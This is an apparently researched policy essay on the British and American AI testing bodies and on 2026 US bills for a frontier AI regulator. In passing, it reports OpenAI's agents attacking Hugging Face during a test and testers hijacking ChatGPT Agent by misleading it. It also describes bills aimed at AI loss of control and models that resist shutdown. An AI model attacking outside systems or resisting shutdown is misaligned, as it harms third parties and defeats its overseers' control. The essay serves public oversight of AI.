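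Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a private evaluator usually wants to work for the company again, and the company can restrict its access or replace it. A government tester does not need the business, but the centre's access also depends on voluntary agreements, so a company can restrict it in much the same way.

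### What British testing adds

Both institutes have found weaknesses that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The testers combined two previously unknown software flaws with a way of misleading the agent, and could take over the computer it was using in about half their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them versions of its models without some of the usual protections and unreleased designs for its safeguards, and they sent back more than a dozen detailed reports.

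An adviser without powers can work well in a case like this, where the company wanted to know about the flaws, could fix them cheaply, and gave the testers more access than any outsider could have got from the finished product.

The British institute now seems to contribute more than its American counterpart. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, though the centre may have reported flaws privately. The British institute also has closer links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators.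 British ministers therefore have an adviser who is close to the prime minister and belongs to a large technical organisation, which is roughly what supporters of the American centre's move to the White House hope for.

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, postpone a release or repair a flaw. It also cannot demand to see what happens before a company offers a model for testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own research network, and a test shortly before release might not have revealed that risk. European officials can now at least send a company formal questions about such incidents and fine it if it does not answer.

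Britain depends on the American government too. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its wording covered the British officials who had helped to test Fable. A British law could not have restored their access while the American ban was in force.

### Britain's undecided regulator

No British regulator is responsible for frontier models as such. A 2023 government white paper left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not passed them. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

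On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a Cabinet committee on AI. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to the magazine Business Quarter, so the choice of a regulator will have to wait too.

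Seeking an international agreement before choosing a regulator makes some sense, because most of the companies are American and might delay a British release if Britain made demands that no other country did. But Britain does not need a treaty to decide which of its own bodies would enforce one. If ministers wait for an agreement, the regulator will have no time to hire and train staff in advance, which Ofcom was able to do for online safety.

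Giving the institute legal powers would be the simplest choice, since it already understands the hazard. But it would need lawyers, investigators and an appeals procedure, and companies might be less willing to show unfinished work to a body that could fine them. Ministers could instead copy the 1978 rules on genetic engineering, under which laboratories notified both an expert group and HSE. Similar rules could require AI developers to notify the institute and a regulator before releasing a model, and to let the institute test it. The main weakness is that the regulator might not know enough to recognise when the institute's advice called for action.

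### Hiring and keeping the experts

Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in private companies. The ordinary federal pay scale has a maximum of a little under $200,000 a year. The British institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, much more than most civil servants earn.

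Even at government rates, $10 million does not go far. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office costs, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing:

$10,000,000 ÷ $250,000 = 40

This makes the quality of the existing staff rather surprising. Transformer describes the American centre as widely respected for having some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Such people have clearly accepted lower pay. This supports the idea that a clear public mission can attract staff the government could not otherwise afford, but it does not show that a government could recruit hundreds of them.

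Keeping staff has been harder in Washington, at least at the top. The centre lost three chiefs in about a year, and the Associated Press reports other departures. Pay does not explain why Burns left after four days. His removal may also have discouraged other applicants, because only a few companies build frontier models and most people with the relevant experience have worked for at least one of them. A government that rejects people for a past job at the wrong company will have very few candidates left. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to keep an official away from decisions about a former employer. This makes work harder for a small team, but much less so than losing the official.

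Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty", a few years in government before they return to other work. American law already lets universities and some nonprofit organisations lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, which widens the choice of experts without requiring anyone to give up a career. These loans do not cover people who stay on an AI company's payroll. Such people would have the most recent knowledge of how their company trains its models, but they would be testing their own employer's products or those of its rivals. A short tour creates a milder conflict of interest, since an official who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason not to annoy it now.

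The case for regular turnover is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist moving to the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. Older tests checked only whether it had booked the right one, but it might have made a serious mistake along the way, so a tester now has to examine every step. Somebody who left a laboratory five years ago would have had little practice at this. But if a body's experts all leave after two years, their successors may not know what a company promised or which weaknesses the body found in an earlier model. HSE dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by combining its own permanent unit with paid help from the Atomic Energy Authority. The American centre would need a larger and more predictable budget to do the same. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish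 the centre in law, thinks its budget will eventually be closer to $100 million a year.

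## American proposals for a frontier AI authority

The federal centre that tests AI models cannot stop a release, and the officials who stopped one in June 2026 had to use export law. Members of Congress from both parties want a permanent arrangement, but they disagree about who should run it.

The list of candidate bodies has changed little since 2023. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compared a new agency, an office inside an existing department such as Commerce, and a unit in the White House. It weighed the first two options by setting the advantage of a single mission against the cost and delay of creating a new agency. A White House unit could coordinate other bodies but not regulate anyone itself.

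In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for the most extreme risks of AI. It listed an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible overseers, without choosing one. A bill introduced in Congress that December proposed an AI Safety Review Office, which would also have overseen advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

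### Six proposals and the bodies they name

The current proposals name almost every body on those earlier lists, and add some from the security services.

| Proposal | Body | Main power | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, through a new Under Secretary | License private assessors; suspend a model in an emergency | Export controls; model testing, at a centre the bill does not mention | Experience of safety regulation; staff for the new office |
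| American AI Security Act | Commerce for rules, National Security Agency (NSA) for reviews | Hold up a release for up to 60 days and recommend changes | Hacking; secret intelligence about attackers | Deep knowledge of biology; experience of regulating companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Cyber attacks; critical infrastructure | Knowledge of how companies train and test models |
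| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy | Evaluate models; fine developers that deploy without complying | Supercomputers; nuclear weapons research | Experience of approving commercial products |
| Warner's framework | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Lead the testing and verification of models | Measurement; model testing | Inspectors and a record of enforcement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | Protect the public from AI risks, with a pause on advanced AI until it exists | Only what its first recruits bring | Staff, procedures and a budget |

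None of these bodies combines hazard expertise, sector expertise and regulatory skill. Several also have missions that could conflict with overseeing AI. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and the NSA uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments, so it might see a model's hacking ability as useful as well as dangerous.

### Commerce and its licensed assessors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It classifies developers by how much they spend and earn. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI counts as "large" with only $50 million in revenue over three years, so the bill would cover some well-funded companies that the California and New York laws miss. A "very large"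 developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The Under Secretary would license private assessors, called independent verification organisations, rather than test models. Each very large developer would hire one. The assessor could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. It would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk.

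Developers would choose their own assessors, much as English builders could choose their own inspectors. To limit the harm this could cause, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the assessor had found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill also gives assessors almost complete immunity from lawsuits. This may persuade firms to enter a new and risky business, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

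The proposed standard is very loose. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Nobody has an agreed method for weighing faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent assessors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how the bill sets up the office that would carry it out. The bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. The fees it allows cover only the cost of registering developers. Yet the new official would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, assessors and changes to models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports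 that an earlier version would have put the existing Commerce centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre.

The Commerce Secretary, not the Under Secretary, would hold the strongest power. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts it. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
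2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has the burden of justifying the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the Secretary rules earlier on the company's challenge, it lapses seven days after that ruling. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
4. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
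5. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating any order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so deliberately can go to prison.

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but need not agree. This gives the expert a weak right, though it is more than the government's testers had in June, when they had no right to be heard before Commerce shut off Anthropic's models. Under this procedure, Anthropic would also have received the evidence before a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

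The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might avoid the clause by citing another reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign spies. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### Security agencies and the Energy Department

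Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

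Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The argument is convincing for hacking, where the best evidence about attackers is often secret. For biological weapons, the NSA would have to borrow experts from elsewhere. President Trump's June order already gives the NSA a voluntary version of the hacking review, so the bill would mainly make the review mandatory and extend it to more dangers.

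The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act to address harm after it has started. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by an AI system had killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Secretary would first consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains.

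The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps power companies, hospitals and local governments defend their networks. CISA would update the bill's definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Its staff could judge fairly well how a shutdown would affect a hospital that relied on the model, but they would find it harder to judge whether a developer had regained control.

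Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a more basic gap in the bill, which covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover it, just as California's rules apparently did not.

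A bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to give the department detailed information about their models, including their training and architecture. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

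The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so its scientists are used to secret work on extreme hazards. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* expects both industry and civil liberties groups to question product approvals by an energy agency. It also notes that the bill requires annual reports to Congress but has no standing system for reporting incidents. Without one, evaluators might not learn which dangers their tests had missed, which would make the tests hard to improve.

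### The standards institute or a new agency

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review, describes two more proposals. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, published a framework in July that would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. NIST already houses the Commerce centre, so it would start with more hazard expertise than most other candidates. But it writes voluntary standards and rarely has to force anyone to comply. As with the British institute, legal powers might make companies less open with it.

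Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want a new AI agency. Their bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the agency exists. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems, and resist being shut down. Models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a court might read the ban as covering existing products.

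Biber's theory of neglected duties supports creating a new agency, and during a pause that agency could also train its staff before it had to judge anything. But a pause would have very serious drawbacks, because American companies would have to stop work while competitors abroad continued, and the government would be under enormous pressure to finish designing the agency.

### An industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission

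On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

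A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan, as did Elon Musk.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, for an independent AI regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the financial markets. The plan was meant to satisfy banks worried about cyber attacks as well as AI companies annoyed by the government's sudden interventions in June. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not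 yet seen it. Officials had not settled how to pay for the regulator, what it would test, or exactly what the SEC would do.

Both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, generally subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that disagrees can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Members fund FINRA through fees and fines, so the government gets far more supervision than the SEC's budget would buy. A private body can also pay specialists more than the civil service can, which makes the model very attractive for AI.

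The comparison is also weaker because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget or the market. There are only about five frontier laboratories. If they shared the regulator's cost equally, each would provide about a fifth of its income. The government might also depend on the products of a company the regulator wanted to punish.

The SEC would also have to supervise a subject its staff don't know, since they understand accounts, disclosure and fraud, not biological weapons. They could not leave the technical decisions entirely to the private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator that blocked a model would probably face the same challenge, and SEC officials would then need to understand the tests well enough to uphold or reverse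 the decision. Making the tests compulsory would almost certainly need an act of Congress too, because the SEC's present powers concern securities.

Vinh Nguyen and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea but raise several objections. They know two of the possible hosts well, since Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and co-author Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

The article warns that companies would be paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest too. The article therefore recommends that funding for writing the standards come only from neutral sources. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest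 institutions would carry out the evaluations.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a frontier AI authority than it has ever been for FINRA. A test that shows how a model could attack a power grid could also help an attacker, and a body with early access to every company's models would be an obvious target for spies. But if security agencies controlled everything, outsiders could not check the authority's work. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings to the company, and keeping the most dangerous details secret. They want these categories fixed in advance because officials tend to classify more and more without a set limit.

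Evaluators' access to models matters just as much. Companies now decide what evaluators may see for each release, under confidentiality agreements. The article proposes that any funding agreement guarantee access for several years, including to models that companies use only internally, such as the kind involved in the Hugging Face attack.

The plan seems to have lost momentum since July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of the other leading companies agreed. Trump replied that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His voluntary accord with AI companies that autumn keeps the independent auditors from Hassabis's plan but has no regulator that could make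 audits compulsory or expel a company.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA has 30 days to complete a compulsory review and can extend that once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

OpenAI proposed a similar rule in June. Its blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the Commerce centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the centre was late. Khan points out that the reviewer's capacity limits how strong such a requirement can be.

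Suppose the NSA has one team that needs 25 days for each model, and four companies submit models on the same day. The team would finish its reviews on days 25, 50, 75 and 100. The law limits each review to 60 days, so the third and fourth companies may release their models before their reviews are finished. A second team would allow all four reviews to finish by day 50, so a modest difference in staffing can determine whether half the models are fully examined before release. Companies might also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the rules pause the 60-day limit while officials wait for answers.

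The argument for automatic release is that officials could otherwise block a product by doing nothing, as slow decisions on tall buildings held up new homes in England. An agency that could delay indefinitely would also have little reason to hire more reviewers, and a president could use the delay against a company he disliked.

American drug law uses both rules. A company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. But it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes relatively few people. A law on AI could similarly let a developer release a model to a small group of vetted customers if the review ran late, while the general public waited for a decision.

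Delay would have different effects under the other proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill bars deployment by developers that have not complied with the Energy Department's programme, so a slow start to the programme could hold up a company's product. Sanders and Casar's bill pauses development until the new agency exists, so opponents of AI could prolong the pause by obstructing the agency. Under automatic release, by contrast, opponents of regulation benefit from keeping the reviewers short of staff. Khan contrasts OpenAI's blueprint with a plan from Anthropic, which would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

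The FRONTIER Act does not require government review before a model's release. A developer must publish a report on the model, but can do so on the day it comes out. The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take the work. If the office took a year to write its rules and issue a licence, the first compulsory assessments would start two years after the law passed.

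State laws could disappear months before their federal replacements take effect. The bill bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and it does not delay the start of this ban. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But the federal system for receiving incident reports may take 180 days to set up, and developers have a year to publish their safety frameworks. For several months, companies might have no binding duty to report an incident to anyone unless lives were in immediate danger. Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint has the same problem, because Congress could cancel state laws long before the federal replacement worked.

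### More money for the Commerce centre

A separate bill by Obernolte would give the existing centre a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Congress must still approve the money each year.

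Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. At $250,000 per specialist, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, before any spending on computers. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the government 60 days to establish the centre under the new law. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Commerce would have two bodies for the same hazard, one with the testers and the other with the power to license assessors. Moving the centre from NIST to the Under Secretary's office would bring its expertise closer to the officials who make decisions. The centre would also lose some of the distance from enforcement and politics that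 it has at NIST, although the events of 2026 suggest that this distance offers limited protection.

### After the November elections

None of these bills has become law, and any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January must start again in the next. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

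Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsors the Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants a vote before then. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats elected Lieu to their leadership that month, so he will have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce the bill.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, an outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, leaving stricter rules in California or New York in place. It would also require more incident reports, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Many Republicans and AI companies wanted a federal law mainly to prevent different rules in each state, so Trahan may lose the support that made the bill bipartisan.

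She will probably need that support. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Some Republicans have shown interest, however. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety are Republicans.

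Congressional committees also compete over the choice of authority. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Gottheimer's bill went to Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence Committee, and Lieu's went to Homeland Security. A committee that advances a bill usually goes on to oversee the department named in the bill, so its members have a reason to prefer a department they already oversee.

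A special committee on AI could compare all the candidate bodies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled one out as of October, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.
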